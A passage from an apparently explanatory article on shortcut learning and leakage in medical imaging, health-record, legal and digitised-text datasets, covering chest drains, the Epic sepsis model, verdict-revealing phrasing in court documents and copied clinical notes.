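This difference alone doesn't prove that the model used the drain, since treated patients may differ from untreated ones in other visible ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. It tested models on two collections of X-rays and found that they were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, even in patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

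### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers got X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from an online collection, many of which came from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to be less prone to this problem.

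Models trained on either dataset did very well on new images from that dataset and much worse on the other. AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for models trained on one dataset and from 0.992 to 0.76 for models trained on the other. Simpler models had the same problem. To check whether the gap merely reflected different definitions of COVID-19, the researchers counted a patient in one of the Spanish collections as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained.

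Heatmaps often highlighted the technicians' left and right markers, which differed in style between the sources. They also highlighted arrows on images from the online collection. The markers indicate where an image came from, but the arrows may indicate the diagnosis, since arrows in medical figures usually point out the abnormality.

To test the markers directly, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The positive image's marker multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, and the negative image's marker divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. These figures come from a single pair of images, but swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size, which the researchers did 1,000 times.

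### Whether external validation solves the problem

One might object that these failures only show the need for better external validation, meaning tests on data from other institutions. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model and the COVID-19 models performed worse in such tests, which could have shown their developers the problem.

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the other institution has different practices. For example, a model that detects only chest drains would find 80% of collapsed lungs at any hospital where 80% of the cases on file already have a drain. If that is true of both the hospital where the model was trained and the one where it is tested, the model passes the test. It would still find no cases in an emergency department, where nobody has treated these patients yet.

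Zech and colleagues warned that a model which relies on common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical use, and they gave chest drains as an example. *Slicing Through Bias* found that drains raised confidence in both collections, which supports the warning.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also detect other potential shortcuts at hospitals they had not trained on, including a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered the chest from the front or the back. If either is related to who has COVID-19 at both the training and outside hospitals, it can improve a model's score on outside data. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease, even though the models did better than chance on outside data.

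Better data collection has a similar limit. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. This breaks the link between hospital and label if the rates of positive cases are similar across hospitals. Some evidence suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets and found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in one, which came from computer scientists, but not in the three that medical professionals had curated. Neither measure would remove the drains, however, because hospitals use them mostly on patients who have the condition. Adding more data does not necessarily help either, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control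 of Chest Radiographs* notes.

Testing on data from more hospitals is therefore unlikely to be enough. As with the stamped files, the test cases also have to come from the right stage of the workflow. For collapsed lungs, that means X-rays taken before anyone inserted a drain, and these could come from the same hospital as the training data.

### Newer medical models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that drains remain a problem, though most test specialised medical models. Several concern vision-language models, which take both images and text. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites earlier work in which six such models did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. The study examines MedCLIP, which learned from medical images and reports. The researchers attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, to different layers of its image network and trained them on ordinary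 hospital X-rays, without building in a shortcut. They report shortcut learning at different layers. This shows that a classifier can find shortcuts in the network's internal features, but not that MedCLIP's own answers depend on them.

A model's explanations can make the problem easier to see. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a case in which the model wrongly reported a collapsed lung and, when it was prompted for evidence, its output cited a chest drain. The researchers think drains and collapsed lungs had often occurred together in the training data. This is only one case, and a model's stated reason isn't always what produced its answer.

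In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents examined the internal features of a chest X-ray model and rated how likely each was to be a misleading cue for a collapsed lung. They found features that responded to chest drains, to the leads of heart monitors, and to text such as "portable" at the edge of the image. The researchers then trained the model to rely less on the features the agents had picked out. In several cases this worked at least as well as training on data in which drains no longer predicted the label, and it needed no human labels for drains.

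Other researchers create the shortcut on purpose to test remedies. In the training data for *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, 75% of the collapsed lungs have drains, close to the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in NIH's test set. These experiments show what a model can learn from such data, but not how often models used in hospitals have learned the shortcut.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that vision-language models can also fail badly on one particular finding while their average accuracy remains good. The researchers repeated their main result on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, because the labels in NIH's collection come from written reports and some of the positive images show patients after treatment. A model that missed every collapsed lung, including those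 with drains, would be failing to detect the disease, but not because it used drains as a shortcut.

### Scanned documents

The clearest evidence on documents comes from the identification codes in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to train and test models that recognise document types. Nearly every page has a code, which the parties to a lawsuit stamped on it to keep track of the documents they handed over. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) points out that documents with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type. This would happen if, for example, someone numbered a whole folder of invoices in one go.

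A model can therefore learn something about a document's type from how the parties numbered their files, but this doesn't help it classify documents from other sources. Earlier research had found that classifiers gave these codes a lot of weight, but had not followed this up. The audit removed the codes from all 400,000 documents, so researchers can now compare a model's answers with and without them.

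There is less evidence about marks that record someone's judgment of a document's contents, such as an approval stamp or an official's handwritten note, than about marks that don't, such as litigation codes. *Handwriting Extraction and Analysis of Signature Lists in Swiss Popular Initiatives* (2026) uses material that would suit a test of such marks. Its lists come from a simulated petition, and the authorities had noted on them whether each entry was valid and, if not, what was wrong with it. The study analyses the signatories' handwriting and doesn't test for shortcuts, but a model trained on such pages to judge validity could learn to read the officials' notes instead of checking the entries.

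Whether a model can read a mark depends partly on image size. In *Page image classification for content-specific data processing*, shrinking the pages limited the models mainly to distinguishing handwriting, typescript and print. Such a model might detect a stamp without being able to read it, which would still be enough to identify approved files in an office that stamps only the files it passes. A vision-language model that receives the page at full size may be able to read the word "approved", so it could identify those files without having seen that office's files before.

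Artificial training documents could add associations of their own. *DocDjinn* (2026) describes a system where a vision-language model designs documents and chooses stamps for them, such as "APPROVED 2024-03-15". If that model tends to put approval stamps on applications that look strong, a model trained on the results could learn to rely on the stamp, even though no official had stamped any of the documents.

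## Orders, timestamps and blank fields in case records

Doctors order white blood cell counts to look for infection, among other things. If a doctor orders one at four in the morning, someone is probably worried about the patient, and the order shows this before the laboratory returns a result. Case records contain orders, the times staff placed them, and fields left blank because nobody ordered the test. A model can learn from all three and, like the stamp on a benefit file, they usually pass a leakage check.

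### When the timing predicts more than the result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared the two kinds of information using 272 common laboratory tests and the records of 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in a single year. The outcome was whether the records showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

They first looked only at whether a patient had had a given test, ignoring the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of them, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, they were less likely to die. With so many patients, even a weak association can be significant, so the 86% doesn't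 measure how strong the associations are. Patients who had a white cell count had 1.45 times the odds of dying compared with those who didn't.

The researchers could then compare the result and the timing as predictors for 210 tests. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 174 of the tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of those 174 (68%). The best model usually used both the result and the timing.

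The white cell count shows how large the effect can be:

| White cell count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal, at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

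Patients with a normal result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm. The hour reflects both a doctor's worry and, like the portable X-ray machine, where the patient is, because early-morning tests are much more common among inpatients. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the association between hour and survival. Some test values also vary naturally over the day.

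The study's models were deliberately simple, each using one type of test, so the study doesn't show that timing would beat a full set of laboratory results. The records date from 2001 to 2006.

### Predictions from hospital charges

In a study of 42.9 million admissions, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues took the idea further by removing the results altogether. A heart attack patient's first-day charges might include two tests for heart damage, a blood culture and an aspirin, but no laboratory values, vital signs or notes.

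| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC of published models with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The gaps are a poor measure of how useful the missing information is, because the data also differed in coverage. The charges came from 973 hospitals and stopped at midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed half an hour of data. The published models covered two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data.

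Clinicians' orders don't account for all of the 0.89 either, because models with only demographic and provider details already captured most of the signal. Another result strengthens the case that clinicians' judgment matters. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than one trained on all patients. The researchers' explanation is that the same action can mean different things in different contexts, so it is easier to infer what a clinician is thinking once the diagnosis is fixed.

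### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American health-record software company, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 external validation, which found 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalisations. The lower performance seems to extend beyond one hospital, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found 0.65.

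Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined whether even these modestly accurate predictions came too late to be useful. The evaluation covered 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment.

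*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives a figure of 53% for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, so the size of the drop depends on which action counts as the first sign. It also quotes Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, who suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Emergency department data are consistent with her suspicion. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) covered 145,885 visits and found that the median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

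Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients. This could be true even if the model mostly repeats what doctors suspect, because an alert might get a busy doctor to act sooner. But the evidence for a benefit is thin. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one study that suggests better outcomes. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. However, the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the extra attention to sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

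Epic released an updated version in 2022 that hospitals can train or fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems. The study's cut-off was the earliest order for an antibiotic, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to judge the severity of suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the model at a fifth health system, where it ran without showing staff its scores.

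| Evaluation | Hospital visits or stays | AUROC before the sepsis criteria were met | AUROC before staff acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Kamran and colleagues | About 77,000 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Updated version, Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Updated version, Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | No drop before cultures or antibiotics; 0.75 before the first lactate order |

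### Why the updated model's score fell less

The model itself may be part of the explanation. Its first version used antibiotics as predictors. A doctor who prescribes them usually suspects an infection already, so this information is mostly missing from predictions made before treatment. Wong and colleagues suggest that including antibiotics as predictors contributed to the first version's poor results. The updated version still uses medications and procedures, which also reflect clinicians' actions.

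The evaluations also used different definitions of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues combined criteria from two US government definitions, while Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the same model on the same patients had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending only on the definition of sepsis.

The studies also included different patients. Kamran and colleagues studied hospitalised adults, while the two newer studies also included people who visited an emergency department and went home. Most people who went home are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis, and they made up 68% of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' study. Among only the patients admitted through the emergency department, that study's AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

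Wong and colleagues avoided most of these problems in one comparison by running both versions on the same patients. The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the updated one did better at every site, including before clinicians' first order. The improvement is therefore probably real. But the difference between a drop of 0.15 and a drop of about 0.02 does not show that the updated version relies on clinicians much less.

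### What truncation cannot measure

Excluding predictions after some cut-off is called truncation. It is useful for measuring how well the model does before a particular recorded action. It doesn't measure how much of the model's performance came from clinicians, partly because, as Yang and colleagues explain, truncation changes which patients and predictions remain.

Suppose a model uses only vital signs taken on a fixed schedule, so that doctors' decisions can't influence it. Half of the patients with sepsis are obviously ill on arrival, and the model ranks them above patients without sepsis 95% of the time. The other half have subtle signs, and for them the figure is 65%. The overall AUROC is 0.80. Doctors order tests for the obviously ill patients immediately, so truncation removes these patients and the AUROC falls to 0.65. The AUROC falls because the easy cases are gone, so the drop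 doesn't show that the model had been copying the doctors.

A similar effect may explain the odd lactate result. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The second measure tends to be higher when a larger share of cases is positive, so sepsis was probably more common in the remaining group and the patients harder to tell apart, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. Dutta and colleagues say in their discussion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with that fall in AUROC.

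Truncation can also fail to detect a model's reliance on clinicians' judgment. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient might check their temperature every hour instead of every four hours, well before anyone orders a culture. If the model has learned that frequent readings go with sepsis, it is using the nurse's suspicion, and its score would hold up after truncation. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which patients were more likely to have a cardiac arrest if nurses had recorded their vital signs more often.

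The label also causes a problem that no cut-off can fix. A patient counts as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody suspected a patient's sepsis, the evaluation treats the patient as not having it and counts a correct alert as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out cases that never received treatment. The alerts were also live at their sites, so an alert could have prompted the orders that the definition requires. They think this effect was small, because the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level. Silent testing, as in Dutta and colleagues' study, avoids this effect.

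The label can be late as well as incomplete. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Wong and colleagues' study, the median correct alert came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before that point, depending on the site. Many of those alerts might therefore have come no earlier than a clinician would have decided to treat, although clinicians may decide faster when reading a case summary than when working on a busy ward.

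One alternative is to leave a long gap between the model's last input and the event. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the laboratory results of 3,905 cancer patients to predict complications over the next two years. Because tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the work-up that leads to it, they re-evaluated the model without events from the first 90 days. Its AUROC barely changed for death and fell by 0.030 to 0.062 for the other groups of complications. This is decent evidence that the model does more than detect a work-up in progress. But removing early events also changes the sample. With a gap of 180 days, fewer than about half of the positive cases remained for several complications, and the researchers attribute part of the decline to the loss of patients whose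 complications recur.

### Blank fields

Researchers call the absence of a value "informative missingness" when it carries information about the case. For example, if a record has no lactate result, probably nobody thought the patient needed the test.

Sicker patients have much fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 people who had received anaesthetic care, using the anaesthesia staff's rating of each person's health. After adjustment for age, procedure and other factors, patients with a constantly life-threatening disease had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days in the previous year as healthy patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Researchers often discard patients with too little data, which leaves a sicker group than they intended to study.

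Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, measured how useful blank fields are to a model. In 48,336 intensive care records, they paired every measurement, such as a blood result, with a second input that was 1 if staff had taken the measurement and 0 if they had not. They then trained models with and without these second inputs.

When the models classified each record at the end of the stay, the extra inputs raised AUROC by 1.2% to 7.7%, most for predicting length of stay. The gain for sepsis persisted at a hospital system that had not supplied the training data. But a complete record includes the tests that staff ordered after they had recognised the sepsis, so success on this task is weak evidence that the models could give early warning.

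The researchers also had the models predict sepsis every hour, using only what was in the record so far. With the extra inputs, the model detected some true cases earlier but also raised more false alarms, and its overall AUROC was slightly lower (by 0.9%) than without them. This is roughly what we would expect if the blanks mainly reflect whether staff are already investigating. Singh and colleagues also cite an earlier public competition on sepsis prediction, where entries with more elaborate missingness features lost more accuracy at a hospital system the entrants had never seen.

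### The case for keeping these signals

Agniel and colleagues object to treating any of this as noise. In their view, a test order placed at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which appears nowhere else in the record. A hospital planning its beds would lose useful information by deleting such details.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, using general-purpose models trained on the records of a children's hospital in Toronto. Four of their eight models received each laboratory test as a single event, the finished result, while the other four received separate events for stages such as the order, sample collection and result. The researchers then used each model for 74 prediction tasks, all but one of which called for a prediction at midnight on the day of admission.

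Including the stages raised AUROC by 0.007 on average and helped on 64 of the 74 tasks, but training took 35.6% more computation. Much of the gain may come from predicting the hospital's own behaviour, since 27 of the tasks were to predict transfusions, procedures, scans or medications. Another 44 were to predict abnormal laboratory results, and when orders are included, the model's input at midnight shows which tests are still pending. Predicting the hospital's behaviour is legitimate if the aim is to forecast workload, but it is weaker evidence that the model has captured the patient's condition.

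The gain disappeared when the researchers applied the models to adult patients at a Boston hospital. They think this is because the timing of orders and results depends on local practice. However, the test was hard because the Boston data had no workflow stages and nearly 70% of its codes were unrecognized by the Toronto models. It is still unclear whether a model would do actual harm at a hospital with conflicting habits.

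### When an alarm repeats a suspicion

Suppose two patients have the same early sepsis, but a doctor has suspected it and ordered tests for only one of them. A model that relies on orders raises an alarm for that patient, and the doctor may mistake it for independent confirmation, as with the inked moles. The model raises no alarm for the other patient, which may reassure staff who trust it. It misses the same case the doctor missed, as would a second check that relied on the first reviewer's stamp.

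Yang and colleagues warn that the same gap can appear across whole hospitals. Where staff are stretched or less able to recognise a problem, they order fewer of the tests the model depends on, so the model has less data in the hospitals that most need help. The updated Epic model has a mild form of this dependence. It can't produce reliable scores in the first hour without a complete blood count result, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

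An alarm based on orders can also mislead the person who placed them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model may still report a high risk because of the original order. If the doctor orders more tests to find out why, those orders could raise the score again.

The same problem can arise outside hospitals, such as when a company uses a model to review the logs of its AI agents. If the logs show when an engineer paused an agent or opened an investigation, the model could score well on past incidents by flagging the cases that engineers had already found. As with the stamped files, the company would have to test the model on logs from before anyone intervened. The test would also need to include incidents that were discovered by some means other than the engineers' suspicion.

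A model of what clinicians do can still help with oversight if people compare it with something that doesn't depend on clinicians' actions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of two models used with a scan for blood clots in the lungs. One predicts the patient's risk from what the doctor does after the scan, and the other reads the scan itself. If the first predicts a low risk and the second a high one, either the image model has misread the scan or the doctor has missed a clot, and either way someone should look at the scan again.

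## Template wording in notes, court decisions and scanned text

People who write the same kind of letter every week soon start to fill in a form, copy last month's letter or follow the house style. Software adds more standard wording, such as a paragraph it inserts whenever a clerk selects a particular outcome code.

The choice of template often depends on the decision. The benefit office's appeal paragraph, for example, goes only into refusals. Wording that goes into every letter gives no information about the decision. In one group of American court cases, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same stock phrase about remand (sending a case back for a new decision) in 96% of the cases a party had won and 96% of those it had lost. Deleting all language about remand lowered the AUROC of the paper's models by at most 0.017.

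### Facts written after the verdict

Many researchers have trained models to predict court judgments, usually from the section that sets out the facts. This section can give away the verdict even though it comes first on the page, because judges normally write the whole document once they know the result, and they choose and describe the facts partly to explain it. For example, a judge who rejects a claim may mention that the employee "failed to" complain at the time, a detail the judge might have left out if the claim had been upheld.

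Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and concluded that only about 7% did. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) summarises the problem as one where models are given judgments that include the verdict. This makes the problem sound easier to fix than it is, because the review mainly criticised the use of facts sections, and deleting the verdict doesn't change those sections.

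One remedy is to use documents from before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues tried this in 2021 with cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and their models did worse. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* that this could be because the earlier documents leak less, or because they may lack facts that the court legitimately relied on later.

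Watson and colleagues studied 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal. Researchers can rarely get the original claim forms, so the team used summaries of the facts that a language model had extracted from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome. They trained classifiers to predict a win, a loss or some other result from these summaries and a short description of each claim. The best classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model identified 200 of these phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, where 100 is perfect.

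| What the predictions used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, but no giveaways in the test | 60.85 |
| No giveaways in training | 61.62 |
| Law PhD students reading the same summaries and claim descriptions | About 51 |

A model using only the 200 phrases beat the students. Yet the classifier lost only 1.4 points when the researchers removed the phrases from the test, and 0.65 points when they retrained it without them. Other wording must therefore carry nearly the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that a model can find useful legal signal without the shortcuts.

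Leaks that the list missed in the remaining text would produce the same result, and the list was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, two legal experts agreed with each other 73% of the time about which were giveaways, and the language model agreed with one expert 67% of the time and with the other 53%. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages, which everyone would know before the hearing. The retrained classifier's input was also still summaries of documents that judges wrote after deciding.

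Spangher and colleagues have more direct evidence that judges' accounts of the facts lean towards their verdicts. They measured how well framing and tone alone predicted the winner in American district court cases. For cases that went to trial, where the facts come from the judge's findings, the AUROC was 0.718 in one group and 0.656 in another. For rulings on early requests to dismiss, where the facts come from the complaint the plaintiff filed before any decision, it was only 0.573 and 0.538. Cases that reach trial differ from others in many ways, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

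A model can forecast lawsuits without any of this text. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) assembled the filings from 102,721 American civil cases and made a new forecast at each filing. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. The model could compare each case only with similar ones that had ended before that case began.

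The model's forecasts of whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle were right 61% of the time. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, so always predicting a loss would do noticeably worse, though the comparison is rough because longer cases contribute more forecasts. When the model gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95% to 97% of the time. The record at each point still included earlier rulings by the same court, such as decisions on motions. Using them is legitimate because a litigant who wanted a forecast would also know about them.

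### Labels printed on the document

Courts also publish structured information about their decisions, such as the type of court and the form of the document. Developers like to use these fields as labels because they are already available for millions of decisions. But a decision's standard heading often contains the same information.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested a trace-only baseline on court registries in France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The baseline program searched the first 1,500 characters of each document for the name of a label and, if it found none, guessed the most common one. It distinguished Dutch judgments from advisory opinions with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common label. It identified the type of French court with 84% accuracy, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common label.

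Ovcharov then masked the label names and gave nine language models the same documents again. Across six tasks, accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task. Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch task, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1 points. The models that still did well used another cue that masking had left in place, the name of the office that issues all the advisory opinions.

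A printed label doesn't always matter, however. On the French task, masking the label lowered the median model's score by only 1.1 points, so most models could identify the court in other ways.

The leaks also distorted comparisons between models, so someone who chose a model from the original scores might have chosen the one that was best at finding the heading. On the Dutch task, the best and worst models were 0.6 points apart with the label names present and 47.6 points apart without them. In two other tasks, one model scored highest on the original documents, but Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest once the names were masked.

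Most of these labels were part of the decisions. In Lithuania, though, the court portal had added a header to all 1,000 documents in the sample, stating the case type and subject. Removing the header reduced the number of documents with a leak to 58 and lowered the search program's accuracy at naming the case type from 75% to 49%.

### Facts invented for empty forms

Developers increasingly use language models to extract the facts from judgments, and the extraction can add template wording that no court wrote. Spangher and colleagues found an example in their own legal dataset, which they built from a pool of about 1.16 million district court opinions and describe in an appendix to a paper mainly about human preferences.

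The first version of the dataset had obvious leaks. The extracted facts included verdicts and awards, and 17% to 22% of the opinions in each group dealt with matters that arise after a case has ended, such as legal fees. The researchers rebuilt the dataset, using six rounds of instructions to exclude everything from the ruling onwards. They also had a separate language model try to name the winner from the facts of each case, and revised the process until this check found no genuine leaks.

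A classifier based on word frequencies then found leaks that the case-by-case check had missed, including standard statements about remand and settlement. The check could miss them because a phrase can look harmless in one case and still be much more common among winners.

After fixing those, the researchers read 60 cases by hand, 20 from each of three groups. In one group, the language model had invented 5 of the 20 facts sections. The originals of these five were consent-remand forms, in which the parties agree to send a case back for a new decision. The forms contained no facts, but the model's instructions required them, so it produced some from a template. Four of the five cases had the positive label.

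The group had 52,841 cases. The researchers dropped 2,639 (5.0%) that came from consent forms or other very short documents, and 94% of the dropped cases were positive.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on words | 0.740 | 0.719 |
| Model based on written criteria | 0.641 | 0.630 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the text | 0.784 | 0.782 |

The invented text helped the word-based classifier most, probably because such classifiers are best at detecting repeated phrases. The strongest model's performance barely changed, so someone monitoring only that model would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The dropped cases were also unusually easy to classify from their wording, so part of each fall in performance may come from losing easy cases rather than from a change in how the model treats the others.

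No check of the raw text could have found the invented facts, because they weren't in it. The form states that the parties agree to a remand, and the extraction instructions correctly exclude that statement. With nothing left to extract, the language model invents a plausible history that doesn't identify a winner. It does this mainly for consent remands, which nearly always have the positive label, so the stock history predicts the label.

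Searching the court's documents for suspicious phrases would miss the history, which doesn't reveal the outcome on its own. A classifier can score well by exploiting the repeated wording, but that doesn't show that the extracted facts are false, so someone has to compare them with the original document. Once the researchers knew the cause, they could prevent the problem with a simple rule that skips source documents without facts.

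### Copied clinical notes

Doctors' notes also contain a lot of reused text. Record software lets a doctor start today's note from yesterday's, or insert a standard examination that lists every finding as normal until someone changes it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined about 104 million notes from one American health system and found that 50.1% of the text repeated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those from 2020, and nearly half of the repeated text came from a different author.

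Copying can make one judgment look like several. Suppose a doctor writes "likely pneumonia" on Monday and colleagues copy the phrase into Tuesday's and Wednesday's notes. A model then receives the diagnosis three times, although only one doctor may have considered it. The phrase may also stay in the notes after a scan has ruled out pneumonia.

In *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) tested how repetition affects models on four prediction tasks. Removing duplicate text usually did little harm, and in some circumstances it significantly improved predictions. When the researchers added duplicates of existing notes, some correct predictions became wrong, even though the copies contained no new information about the patient. The study doesn't show how often copied diagnoses, rather than other repeated text, cause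 such errors in practice.

### Wording that comes from instructions

Instructions to paid workers can produce something close to a template even when everyone writes their own sentences. For one widely used test of language understanding, workers read a description of a picture and wrote one new sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Models then had to use the description to classify each sentence as one of these three types.

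Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the workers' sentences. It was right about 67% of the time, roughly twice as often as guessing, although the task makes no sense without the description. Many workers had used the same shortcuts, such as adding a word like "nobody" to make a sentence false. Ovcharov describes the labels printed on court decisions as a legal version of this problem.

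Instructions to volunteers had a more visible effect on Newspaper Navigator, a Library of Congress dataset of photographs, maps, cartoons and other items that software found in 16.3 million digitised newspaper pages. Volunteers had drawn boxes around such items to train the software. They were instructed to include any relevant text, such as a photograph's title, so the software learned to include it too.

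### What digitisation adds and removes

Almost all the pages in Newspaper Navigator came from microfilm, so the choice of newspapers also depended largely on what librarians had decided to film decades earlier and whether the film was good enough. Newspapers that nobody filmed are mostly missing from the data, and Black newspapers are scarce, especially from before the American Civil War.

Microfilming also changed the pictures, because it tends to lose detail in dark tones. The collection has four pages from 1910 with the same photograph of the writer and civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois. His features are distorted in all four, and in one he is little more than a silhouette. Two of the pages came from the same reel and still look different. Software that searches for similar pictures could match two unrelated photographs because both have a crease or a smudge.

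Scanned text can contain phrases that nobody wrote. The term "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in scientific papers and in language models' answers, although no such technique exists. According to Gizmodo, it may come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls printed in columns. Software seems to have read across the page and joined words from two unrelated lines. A translation error may have helped spread the phrase, since the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" look almost identical.

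Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* describes how researchers at Queensland University of Technology traced the phrase through language models. Models older than GPT-3 did not produce it, which gave the researchers a rough date for its arrival. They think it came from Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that many AI companies use for training. Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase. The researchers call such leftovers "digital fossils". The route from the 1959 page to the models is plausible, but parts of it are inferred. The case shows that a processing error can pass through training and reappear as an apparent fact. Unlike the legal examples, the phrase doesn't reveal anyone's decision.

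### Modern text in old books

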